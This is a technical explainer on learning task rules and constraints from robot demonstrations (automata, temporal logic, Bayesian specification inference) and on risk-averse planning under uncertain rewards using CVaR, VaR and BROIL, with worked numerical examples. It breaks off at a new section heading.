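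A deterministic finite automaton expresses a rule as a machine with a fixed number of modes. Each event in a run can move the machine to another mode, and the run satisfies the rule if the machine ends in an accepting mode. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a task that can be written this way. A robot must reach a recharge tile without touching lava, and if it steps in water, it must cross a drying tile before it recharges. If we end the run when the robot recharges, four modes are enough: dry, wet, charged and failed. Only charged is accepting. Water moves the machine from dry to wet, and a drying tile moves it back to dry. The recharge tile moves it from dry to charged but from wet to failed, and lava always moves it to failed. The runs "water, drying tile, recharge" and "water, recharge" end on the same tile, but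 the automaton accepts only the first.

### A reward that fits the demonstrations and still leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show how fragile a learned reward can be. They removed the water and drying tiles, leaving only the task of recharging while avoiding lava, and inferred a reward from demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile, in the top left corner, and kept the same reward and discount factor, the agent's best route ran through lava.

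A robot that loses points for entering lava can avoid it in one situation and cross it in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching a charger earns 10 points and entering a lava square loses 3. Charger A is two steps away over safe ground. Charger B is two steps away across one lava square, or six steps away around it. With a discount factor of 0.69, going to A is worth 10 × 0.69² = 4.76 points, crossing the lava to B is worth 4.76 − 3 × 0.69 = 2.69, and going around it to B is worth 10 × 0.69⁶ = 1.08. The robot goes to A, as would someone who dreads lava. If we remove A, the robot crosses the lava to reach B. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would go around instead, for 7.35 points against 6.18. The rule G ¬lava ("never enter lava") excludes the crossing whatever the discount factor.

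Keeping only one reward is part of the problem, because a few demonstrations give little information about how large a penalty is. But another argument for rules is that they are easier to combine. Adding two rewards requires choosing their relative scale, and the resulting behaviour can change completely with that choice and with the discount factor. Two rules can be joined with a logical "and", so a run satisfies the combination only if it satisfies both.

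In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot already has the rule "recharge and avoid lava" and must learn the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. The system searched 930 candidate rules, each combined with the known one, and found the exact missing rule in about 95 seconds. An agent that satisfies the combined rule stays out of the lava, even on a map with a charger missing.

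Rules can't directly express some goals, such as "run as fast as possible," although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that such a goal can sometimes be turned into a rule. For example, if a runner risks losing at every step, the rule "win the race" already calls for speed. Rules also don't distinguish small violations from large ones, so a posterior over rules can give the probability of a violation but not its severity.

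### Inferring rules from templates

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so a system that infers one needs a smaller set to search. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) narrows the set with a template. Each candidate rule has three parts joined by "and": conditions that must always hold (the robot does not collide with anything), things that must happen eventually (each dish the meal calls for reaches the table), and pairs of steps that must happen in a fixed order. A person supplies the propositions and the list of possible clauses, and the system infers which clauses belong to the task.

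1. **The prior** is a program that writes random rules. It includes each candidate clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. For the order of the steps, Shah and colleagues try three versions. The first puts all the steps in one sequence. The second shuffles them and cuts the shuffled list into separate chains, starting a new chain after each step with probability 0.3. The third arranges them in trees, where each step must come before everything below it.

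2. **The likelihood** depends on the number of clauses, because Shah and colleagues do not want to assume a model of the demonstrator. A rule with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and they treat all of these as equally likely. When a demonstration satisfies both of two rules, the ratio of their likelihoods is

$$\frac{P(\text{run}\mid\varphi_1)}{P(\text{run}\mid\varphi_2)} = \frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}}$$

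 so the rule with more clauses gains. A demonstration that violates a rule has a tiny likelihood under it, which they set so that one violation cancels four demonstrations that satisfy the rule.

3. **Sampling** produces the posterior. An algorithm moves from rule to rule, visiting the probable ones more often, and draws 10,000 samples. The system stores each distinct rule with its share of the samples.

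Suppose there are two possible rules for setting a small table. The first, φ₁, is "put out the bowl, put the plate down before it, and never put out the fork". The second, φ₂, is the same without the clause about the plate. φ₁ starts with probability 0.3 and φ₂ with 0.7. A demonstration that puts the plate down first satisfies both rules and doubles the odds of φ₁, raising its probability to 0.46. After two such demonstrations its probability is 0.63, and after five it is 0.93.

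Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true rules, both in a simulated navigation task and with people setting a dinner table. They measured similarity as the number of clauses the two rules share divided by the number of distinct clauses in either. A simpler likelihood, which gives every satisfied rule the same value, led to posteriors full of simple rules that excluded very little.

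A longer version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), adds examples that a person has marked as unacceptable and describes the dinner table in more detail. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with eight objects. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule had one unnecessary clause, that the fork must go down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke that order, so the method inferred a requirement from a common habit.

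A needless clause does little harm at a dinner table, but counting clauses can also mislead us about hazards the demonstrators never met. Suppose the first section's hypotheses "avoid grass" and "avoid grass and lava", with priors of 0.25 and 0.15, are compared in a park without lava. The second has one more clause, so every walk that keeps off the grass doubles its odds relative to the first. After ten walks it is favored by 614 to 1, although none of the walkers ever had to decide about lava. Here the mistake leads to caution, but the same calculation would also lead to a ban on any harmless thing on the list of candidates that happened not to be in the park.

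The likelihood that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used in 2017 avoids this mistake by comparing how often the demonstrators satisfy a rule with how often someone acting at random would. If all n demonstrations satisfy the rule and random behaviour satisfies it with probability r, the rule's weight is proportional to (1/r)ⁿ. Five demonstrations therefore give a weight of 32 to a rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time, and 100,000 to one that it satisfies a tenth of the time. In a park without lava, a random walker satisfies "avoid grass and lava" as often as "avoid grass", so the demonstrations don't change the prior odds between the two rules.

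That likelihood is accurate only if actions have deterministic outcomes or the demonstrator cannot react to what happens. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* extends it to demonstrators whose actions can go wrong and who can then correct course. It encodes all possible runs compactly, so computing time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of a run.

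### Turning demonstrations into labelled paths

A template excludes every rule that it cannot generate. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead searches the infinite set of automata that can be built on a few types of tile. It reduces the search to finding a small automaton that accepts some given paths and rejects others, a problem that computer scientists already know how to solve. Demonstrations do not include rejected paths, so DISS proposes them itself.

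Their example is an 8 × 8 grid where the wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 1/32. The demonstrator slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a charger. Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and reach a charger". One round of the search goes as follows.

1. The program samples a candidate automaton that agrees with all the labels so far, with a preference for small ones.
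2. A planner computes how a mostly competent agent with that task would behave, and the program looks for the points where the demonstration is most surprising. Here, that is the moment when the demonstrator turns towards the drying tile instead of going straight to the charger.
3. The program samples a path that leaves the demonstration at this point and reverses its label. The candidate accepts the direct path from the water to the charger. Since the demonstrator did not take it, the path becomes a negative example.
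4. The next round starts with the new label, which excludes the old candidate. One of the smallest automata that agrees with it requires drying off before recharging.

The program can also label a path as positive when the demonstrator took an action that looks too risky under the candidate. It gives each automaton an energy equal to its description length plus the surprise of the demonstrations under it, and treats the posterior probability as proportional to e^(−energy). It always keeps a change that lowers the energy, sometimes keeps one that raises it, and returns to one of the best candidates every ten rounds, so the search can recover from a wrong early label.

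Given one unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and charging, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Given two complete demonstrations and none of the rules, it also learned that the agent must dry off after touching water. Both times it did better than listing automata by size or choosing the points of departure at random. But these were only two small tests on one map, and the learned automata differed from the true one where the map made them indistinguishable.

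The sampler of Shah and colleagues returns a list of rules with probabilities, so we can answer a safety query by adding up the probabilities of the rules that a planned run would violate. The 2017 method returns only the most probable rule, and its paper leaves summing over all the candidates to future work. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* also aims for the single best rule. Formally, DISS does too, but its search also finds other probable automata, and the energies give their relative probabilities. For example, if the energies of two automata differ by 3, one is about 20 times as probable as the other. A sum over these automata would still miss any that the search did not reach.

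### What it means to satisfy a belief over rules

Once a robot has several possible rules, each with a probability, it needs a definition of doing the task well. Shah, Li and Shah (2020) propose four definitions in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*. In all of them, a run gets +1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each it violates.

- *Most likely* counts only the most probable rule.
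- *Maximum coverage* counts every rule equally, regardless of its probability.
- *Minimum regret* weights each rule by its probability.
- *Chance constrained* sets a tolerated risk δ, takes the rules in order of probability until their total reaches at least 1 − δ, and drops the rest. It weights the remaining rules by their probabilities.

The paper's own example is a belief of 0.3 and 0.7 over two rules with the same structure as φ₁ and φ₂ above. The table gives the scores of three runs. The paper reports the minimum-regret scores, and the others follow from its definitions.

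| Criterion | Plate, then bowl (satisfies both) | Bowl without plate (satisfies only φ₂) | Fork on the table (satisfies neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimum regret | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |

With δ = 0.3, φ₂ alone meets the required probability of 0.7, so the robot ignores φ₁. With δ = 0.1, it must satisfy both rules, and the scores are the same as for minimum regret. The "most likely" criterion and the chance constraint with δ = 0.3 give the same score to putting the plate down first and leaving it out, even though there is a 30% chance that leaving it out is wrong.

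Minimum regret is equivalent to the marginalising described in the first section. If p is the posterior probability that a run satisfies the true rule, the run's score is 2p − 1, so the score of 0.4 for the bowl without the plate corresponds to p = 0.7. Despite its name, the criterion is an average, not a worst-case measure.

The criteria differ more when the best run might fail. Suppose the plate is hard to reach, and a failed attempt leaves the robot no time to place the bowl. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, it is worth 2q − 1 under minimum regret, which is more than the certain 0.4 for not trying only if q is above 0.7. Under maximum coverage, it is worth 4q − 2, which is more than the certain 0 for not trying if q is above 0.5. The threshold is lower because maximum coverage gives the less probable rule as much weight as the other.

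When rules conflict, maximum coverage can satisfy several unlikely rules and ignore a likely one. In one test, Shah and colleagues used three rules with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, where no run could satisfy the third together with either of the others. Maximum coverage satisfied the first two, so it had only a 20% chance of doing the right thing. Minimum regret followed the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the rules come from different experts and the aim is to satisfy as many as possible, and minimum regret when the rules are inferred from demonstrations. None of the four takes account of how harmful a violation would be, unlike some decision rules for rewards, such as CVaR, which averages over the worst outcomes.

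### From a belief to an ordinary decision process

These scores depend on the whole run, but standard planning and learning algorithms expect a reward that depends on the current state. Shah and colleagues solve this by tracking what each rule still requires. At the start, φ₁ requires placing the plate, then the bowl, and never the fork. φ₂ requires placing the bowl and never the fork. Once the plate is down, φ₁ requires the same as φ₂. If the bowl goes down first, nothing can satisfy φ₁ any more.

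The state now includes what each rule still requires, and the robot gets its score when the outcome of every rule is settled. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm for such processes can solve it. The two rules have four and three possible stages, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur. In the worst case, though, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules.

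For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues used the posterior inferred from 30 of the 71 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 rules, and the true one was the fourth most probable. Each of the eight objects was either in place or not, so the table had 256 states, and combining these with the 3,025 stages of the 25 rules gave 774,400 combined states. The robot learned in a simulation where each attempt to place an object had an 80% chance of success. The researchers then ran each learned policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

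| Criterion | Rules kept | Violations on the arm (20 runs) | Violations in simulation (20,000 runs) | Different orders used in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The policy that used only the most probable rule broke the true rule in about half of its simulated runs, because the most probable rule lacked an ordering clause that the true one contains. The other policies almost never broke it. Even the policy with δ = 0.3, which had dropped the true rule, made only 13 mistakes, so the three rules it kept must together have covered the necessary order. The minimum-regret policy used the fewest of the 6,720 valid ways to lay the table, since it also obeyed many rules that were not part of the task.

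This is good evidence for averaging over rules instead of using only the best one, though it comes from a single posterior that Shah and colleagues chose because it was uncertain. The true rule was also among the 25, which a real system could not count on.

The robot can also use this belief to choose what to ask. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain, and the teacher judges it. With φ₁ and φ₂, this means putting down the bowl without the plate, which is acceptable with probability 0.7, whereas the answer for the other two runs is already certain. A yes nearly rules out φ₁, and a no nearly rules out φ₂. In a study where people taught a robot to set a table this way, the inferred rules had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended one. But the robot has to perform a run that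 may be wrong. That is fine when setting a table, but if the run could be dangerous, the robot would have to show it in a simulator instead.

### When the goal is known and the constraints are not

Sometimes the designer knows the reward but not what the demonstrators were avoiding. For example, drivers want to arrive quickly, but they also follow rules that nobody wrote into the reward. *Constraint inference* is the problem of recovering these rules from safe demonstrations. The simplest constraints are rules of the form G ¬p, "p never happens", so the Bayesian approach works as before.

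Suppose three routes of equal length cross a park: over the lawn, through the flower beds and along a path. The lawn and the beds are each independently off limits with a prior probability of 0.2, and walkers choose at random among the permitted routes. Three walkers all take the path.

| Off limits | Prior | Likelihood of three walks on the path | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 1/27 | 0.229 |
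| Lawn | 0.16 | 1/8 | 0.193 |
| Flower beds | 0.16 | 1/8 | 0.193 |
| Both | 0.04 | 1 | 0.386 |

The probability that the lawn is off limits is 0.193 + 0.386 = 0.579, but the best-fit hypothesis forbids both places outright. The likelihood alone will always favour forbidding everything the demonstrators did not use, so a method needs something to counter this. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the usual method as finding the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. This preference for few constraints has the same effect as the prior of 0.2 in the example, but the answer is again a single hypothesis. According to the paper, searching all combinations of constraints is intractable, so people use greedy methods.

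Stronger assumptions can remove the need for a posterior. If demonstrators never break a constraint, every state they visited is safe. If they also always take the best permitted route, any better route must contain a forbidden square, and if only one square on that route is unvisited, it must be the forbidden one. The safety of all other states remains unknown. A robot that stays within the states proven safe doesn't depend on a prior, but one careless demonstrator can invalidate the proof. The argument also fails when a constraint depends on what happened earlier. For example, a tile that was safe for a dry demonstrator to recharge on may not be safe for a wet robot.

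Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, learns a policy directly from the task reward and safe demonstrations, without trying to recover the constraints. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to be one of the demonstrated ones. The agent receives the task reward in states that look demonstrated and a penalty in the others. In an unfamiliar state, the algorithm also pushes the estimated value of an action down towards a limit taken from the nearest demonstrated state, so a large reward cannot easily draw the agent there.

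Earlier methods judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. Fifty steps that each score 0.95 give a product of only 0.08, which makes an agent very timid, yet the agent can still take a step that scores near 0.5 if the reward is high enough. To address this weakness, SafeQIL judges each step separately, so an agent that has strayed can learn to return to safe states. However, its score measures similarity to the demonstrations, not the probability that a state is permitted, so a harmless meadow and a lava field may look equally unfamiliar.

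*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* compares two ways to combine a safety rule written by a designer with an automaton learned from demonstrations. The learning algorithm starts with a tree of all the demonstrated runs and merges similar branches into a compact automaton. This merging also lets it generalise to new runs.

The first way removes unsafe transitions after the automaton is learned. If three continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first as unsafe rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, which may no longer match the demonstrator's preferences. The second way labels each branch with its current stage in the safety rule and merges only branches at the same stage. If no demonstration breaks the rule, the learned automaton provably accepts no run that breaks it.

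The probabilities in this automaton describe how often the demonstrator would do the task in a particular way, and the system treats them as preferences. In an example about an underwater robot, a run that visits a shipwreck and then a school of fish has a probability of 0.0192, but the automaton still accepts it, as it accepts every run with a probability above zero. Unlike the probabilities in a posterior, these don't measure how likely the learned task is to be wrong, so we cannot use them to answer a safety query.

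## How should an agent act when the task hypotheses disagree?

A robot with a posterior over tasks still has to pick a route. In the park from the first section, lava was forbidden with probability 0.444, and a robot at the edge of the lava needs a way to turn this number into a decision. For tasks written as rules, the criteria of Shah and colleagues do this by counting satisfied and violated rules. Rewards also specify how bad each mistake is, and the decision methods for rewards differ mostly in how much weight they give to unlikely but serious mistakes.

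### Expected reward ignores the spread

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this throws away the uncertainty the robot worked to obtain. To see why, let u_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The return of the policy under a reward r is the sum of u_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the average over the posterior moves inside the sum:

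$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]$$

The right-hand side is the return of π under the posterior mean reward function. A policy that is optimal for this mean reward therefore also maximizes expected return over the posterior, however much the hypotheses disagree.

Suppose one robot is certain that it will lose 1 point by crossing a patch of gravel, and another thinks it is equally likely to gain 48 points or lose 50. The mean is −1 for both, so they make the same plan. A safety query would distinguish them, because the probability of losing more than 10 points on the gravel is 0 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second.

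The mean reward reflects how large the possible losses are, so a robot that plans with it is less reckless than one that keeps only the best-fit hypothesis. The equivalence between planning with the mean and planning with the full posterior assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the reward before it finishes. If a robot could find out on the way whether the gravel is harmful, it would have a reason to do so only if it kept the full posterior.

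### One choice under six rules

Suppose a short route through lava is worth 7 points if lava is allowed and −50 if it is forbidden. A long route is worth 1 point either way. All three numbers are relative to staying put, and p is the probability that lava is forbidden.

A robot that uses the best-fit hypothesis treats the more probable of the two hypotheses as certain, so it enters the lava when p is below 0.5.

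For a robot that maximises expected reward, the short route is worth 7(1 − p) − 50p = 7 − 57p. This is more than 1 when p is below 6/57, or about 0.105.

The worst-case rule scores each route by the least favourable hypothesis with nonzero probability, so the short route scores −50 unless p is zero. The robots in Lavaland used a less strict rule, taking the worst of several sampled rewards. If p is 0.05 and a robot draws ten rewards, there is a 60% chance that none of them penalises lava, and in that case it walks in. With 100 draws, the chance is 0.6%.

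Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the outcomes across the posterior. With a level α of 0.9, it is the highest value that the route reaches or exceeds with probability at least 0.9:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}$$

The short route's VaR is 7 up to p = 0.1 and −50 beyond that, so the robot enters whenever p is at most 0.1. The threshold would be the same if the lava penalty were 50 million points. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object to VaR because rare catastrophes fall below the quantile and so don't affect it. They also note that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

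Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the outcomes below that quantile, here the worst 10%. If p is 0.1 or more, lava is forbidden in the whole of the worst 10%, so the short route scores −50. If p is smaller, the worst 10% contains all the cases in which lava is forbidden, and allowed cases make up the rest:

$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{-50\,p + 7\,(0.1 - p)}{0.1} = 7 - 570\,p$$

This CVaR is more than 1 when p is below 6/570, about 0.0105. The threshold is a tenth of the one for expected reward because CVaR averages over only the worst 10% of outcomes, which gives the loss ten times the weight. If the lava penalty were 5,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.00012, because CVaR, unlike VaR, depends on the size of the loss.

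The entropic risk measure replaces the cut-off with a smooth weighting in which worse outcomes count exponentially more:

$$\text{ERM}_a[X] = -\frac{1}{a}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aX}\big]$$

The robot enters the lava if (1 − p)e^(−7a) + p·e^(50a) is less than e^(−a). With a = 0.1, this happens when p is below 0.0028. With a = 0.01 the threshold is 0.080, close to that of expected reward, and with a = 1 it is about 7 × 10⁻²³, which is practically the worst-case rule. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice as doubling a, so the right value of a depends on the units of the reward. CVaR makes the same choice whatever the units.

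| Rule | Score of the short route | Robot enters the lava when |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit hypothesis | 7 or −50, whichever is more probable | p < 0.5 |
| Expected reward | 7 − 57p | p < 0.105 |
| VaR, 10% quantile | 7 up to p = 0.1, then −50 | p ≤ 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 7 − 570p up to p = 0.1, then −50 | p < 0.0105 |
| Entropic, a = 0.1 | −10 log(0.497(1 − p) + 148.4p) | p < 0.0028 |
| Worst case | −50 unless p = 0 | p = 0 |

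At the park's probability of 0.444, only the best-fit robot enters. The others disagree when the probability is smaller. At p = 0.05, for example, the robots that use expected reward or VaR also enter, while the other three stay out.

Papers label CVaR levels differently. The worst 10% is level 0.9 for Brown and colleagues and level 0.1 in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards. It notes that researchers who count losses rather than rewards average the upper tail instead of the lower one.

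### The worst case of a route and the worst case of a step

When a route has many steps, a robot can apply the worst-case rule in two ways. It can find the sampled reward under which the whole route does worst, or it can find the worst reward separately for every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the two versions as

$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\ w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{i}\ w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

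where ξ is a route, φ gives its features and the w_i are weights drawn from the posterior. Suppose one sample gives water −10 and lava +2, and another gives water +2 and lava −10. A route that crosses one square of each scores −8 in the first version and −20 in the second, although no sample gives it −20. The second version is easier to compute, because each square gets one fixed score, its minimum, and the robot can then plan as usual. In the first, the worst sample depends on the whole route, so ordinary planning methods don't apply.

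The second version is more pessimistic, but it worked substantially better in the preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. The first version finds the worst case only if a single sample contains the worst weight for every terrain. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to have a positive or negative weight, and the robot draws ten samples. The chance that at least one sample is negative on all five is only 27%. The second version only needs each terrain to be negative in at least one sample, which has a 99.5% chance of happening.

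### The choice of zero

The cautious rules have a weakness that expected reward does not. Suppose a programmer redefines the features so that the short route is worth zero under every hypothesis. If lava is allowed, this subtracts 7 from both routes, leaving the long route worth −6. If lava is forbidden, it adds 50 to both, leaving the long route worth 51. The task has not changed, because under each hypothesis the gap between the two routes is the same as before.

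A robot that maximises expected reward still enters the lava when p is below 0.105. For a CVaR robot, however, the short route now always scores 0, while the worst outcomes of the long route are those in which lava was allowed and the detour was unnecessary. The long route's CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 51 − 570(1 − p) when p is above 0.9 and −6 otherwise, so the robot enters the lava when p is below 0.91, compared with 0.0105 before the change. A worst-case robot now enters unless it is certain that lava is forbidden.

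This happens because a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. A cautious rule compares outcomes across hypotheses, so it needs a common reference point. The robot will be reluctant to leave whichever option has the same value under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the same effect for any two actions and tried three reference points.

The paper tests three reference points for comparing rewards across hypotheses. The first is the starting state, which is set to zero under every sampled reward, so a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The second is the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, which an unsure robot then tries to repeat. The third is a kind of average over all the routes available in the new environment, the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over them. This controls for some hypotheses giving more reward to everything.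 The second worked best in the paper's comparison. The paper suggests this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and it expects the best choice to depend on the situation.

The fourth reference point is a baseline policy, usually the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call the difference between the robot's return and the demonstrator's the baseline regret (higher is better, despite the name). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference is

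$$\sum_j w_j\,\big(\mu_\pi[j] - \mu_E[j]\big)$$

where μ_π[j] and μ_E[j] are how often the robot and the demonstrator encounter feature j. If the robot steps on grass as often as the demonstrator did, the grass term is zero, and uncertainty about grass stops mattering. The risk comes only from departures. The robot can still do better than the demonstrator, by visiting more often the places that every plausible hypothesis rates highly.

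All four choices depend on an assumption about what is safe. Staying put is a reasonable default in a park but not on a freeway, and copying the demonstrator is only as safe as the demonstrator's own behavior.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

A robot that cares only about the worst cases can become useless. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), lets the user set the balance. With ψ(π,R) as the performance of policy π under reward R, it looks for the policy that maximises

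$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot plans with the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. In the lava example, with the worst 10% as the tail, the threshold for p is 6/(570 − 513λ), which is 0.019 at λ = 0.5 and 0.055 at λ = 0.9. The performance ψ can be the return, which Brown and colleagues call the robust objective, or the baseline regret.

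They then turn the problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Two steps make this possible. The first is to search over the visit counts u instead of over policies, because the return is linear in u. The second is to use a formula for CVaR that works for a finite list of N sampled rewards with probabilities p_R:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - X)_+\big]\Big)$$

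The subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. The best σ is always one of the possible outcomes, which for the short route are 7 and −50. At p = 0.05, σ = 7 gives 7 − 10 × 0.05 × 57 = −21.5, and σ = −50 gives −50. The larger is −21.5, which matches 7 − 570p.

The complete program is

$$\max_{u,\sigma}\ \lambda\,p_R^\top\psi + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,p_R^\top[\sigma\mathbf{1} - \psi]_+\Big)$$

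$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a (I - \gamma P_a^\top)\,u^a = p_0,\qquad u \ge 0$$

The vector ψ contains the performance under each sampled reward, P_a the transition probabilities for action a, and p_0 the probability of starting in each state. The constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, so some policy must produce the counts. The robot recovers that policy by dividing u(s,a) by the total count for state s. According to Brown and colleagues, the program can be solved for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

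### What the linear program does

In the first test, the agent has a prior over reward functions but no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used the worst 1% as the tail. With λ = 1, the agent never replaces parts. With λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values lowered expected return slightly and improved the tail substantially.

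A cautious agent may choose to act at random. Suppose one of two bridges is forbidden, and a robot thinks each is equally likely to be the forbidden one. It gains 10 points for crossing the permitted bridge and loses 10 for crossing the forbidden one. If it always takes the same bridge, its average return is −10 under one of the two hypotheses. If it tosses a coin each time, its average is 0 under both, so the coin toss has the better CVaR. But the robot then crosses the forbidden bridge half the time. The CVaR in BROIL protects against rewards under which the policy does badly on average. It doesn't protect against a single bad run, which matters for hazards that allow only one mistake.

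In the second test, a demonstrator crosses a grid and prefers white squares to red ones, but never visits the top right corner, where the shortest way to the exit runs through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and used the worst 5% as the tail. A robot that plans with the mean takes the shortcut. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the baseline regret and robust objectives differ only in their reference point, but they lead to different paths. With baseline regret, the robot avoids red completely because the demonstrator only walked on white. With the robust objective, it cuts through one red square because white squares may be penalized too, and a long detour crosses many of them.

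BROIL had a better expected return and a better tail than two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one that plans for the worst case. However, Brown and colleagues measured both quantities on the same posterior that BROIL optimises over, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that the robot does well under a real person's reward. They acknowledge that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

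### Scaling it up

The linear program needs a list of all states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, drop both requirements by adjusting the policy gradually. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. The program scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward, which takes more computation but no more data.
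3. It finds the best σ by trying the policy's return under each reward.
4. It makes actions more or less likely according to how good they look, and rewards under which the policy currently does badly get extra weight.

In the last step, the weight of reward r_i is its probability times a multiplier. The multiplier is λ, plus (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the policy's return under r_i is no higher than σ. With λ = 0.5 and the worst 10% as the tail (α = 0.9), the multiplier is 5.5 for rewards in the tail and 0.5 for the others. At λ = 1 the extra term disappears and the method is ordinary training on the mean reward.

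In one test, a point-like robot steers towards a goal past a grey region. The region takes away 500 points with probability 0.05, takes away 40 with probability 0.05, has no effect with probability 0.2, and otherwise adds 40 or 50, for an average gain of 5. With a high λ the robot goes straight through, and with a low one it takes a longer path around. But with λ = 0, training became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 in both expected return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is the tail's sharp boundary, which a reward can cross from one round to the next. They tried the entropic risk measure, which has no such boundary, and got similar results.

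They also tested learning from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of its grey border. In the Reacher task, a robot arm should reach a target, but in the new environment a region that no demonstration entered sometimes lies in the way. The table compares robots that plan with a single best-fit reward, the posterior mean, or the mixed objective.

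| Average per episode | Best-fit reward | Mean reward | Mixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in unfamiliar region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher: steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the cautious robot was also the most active. The three preferences left open whether being in the white area is good in itself. The best-fit reward gave it a small positive value, so the robot optimizing that reward mostly stayed there. Many of the other plausible rewards gave it a negative value, which made staying there risky. The cautious robot picked up trash because that did well under all of these rewards.

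These results are better than a user could expect. For TrashBot, Javed and colleagues report the λ that worked best, 0.8, and for a third task, the Atari game Boxing, the best was 0.3. A user who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose λ this way. The Reacher results come from three training runs with a large spread (102 ± 60 steps at the target). In another TrashBot comparison, in the paper's appendix, the same method collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.04 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1. The method's advantage in trash collected appears in both comparisons, but it stayed almost entirely out of the border in only one.

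### A simulated robot and the mud

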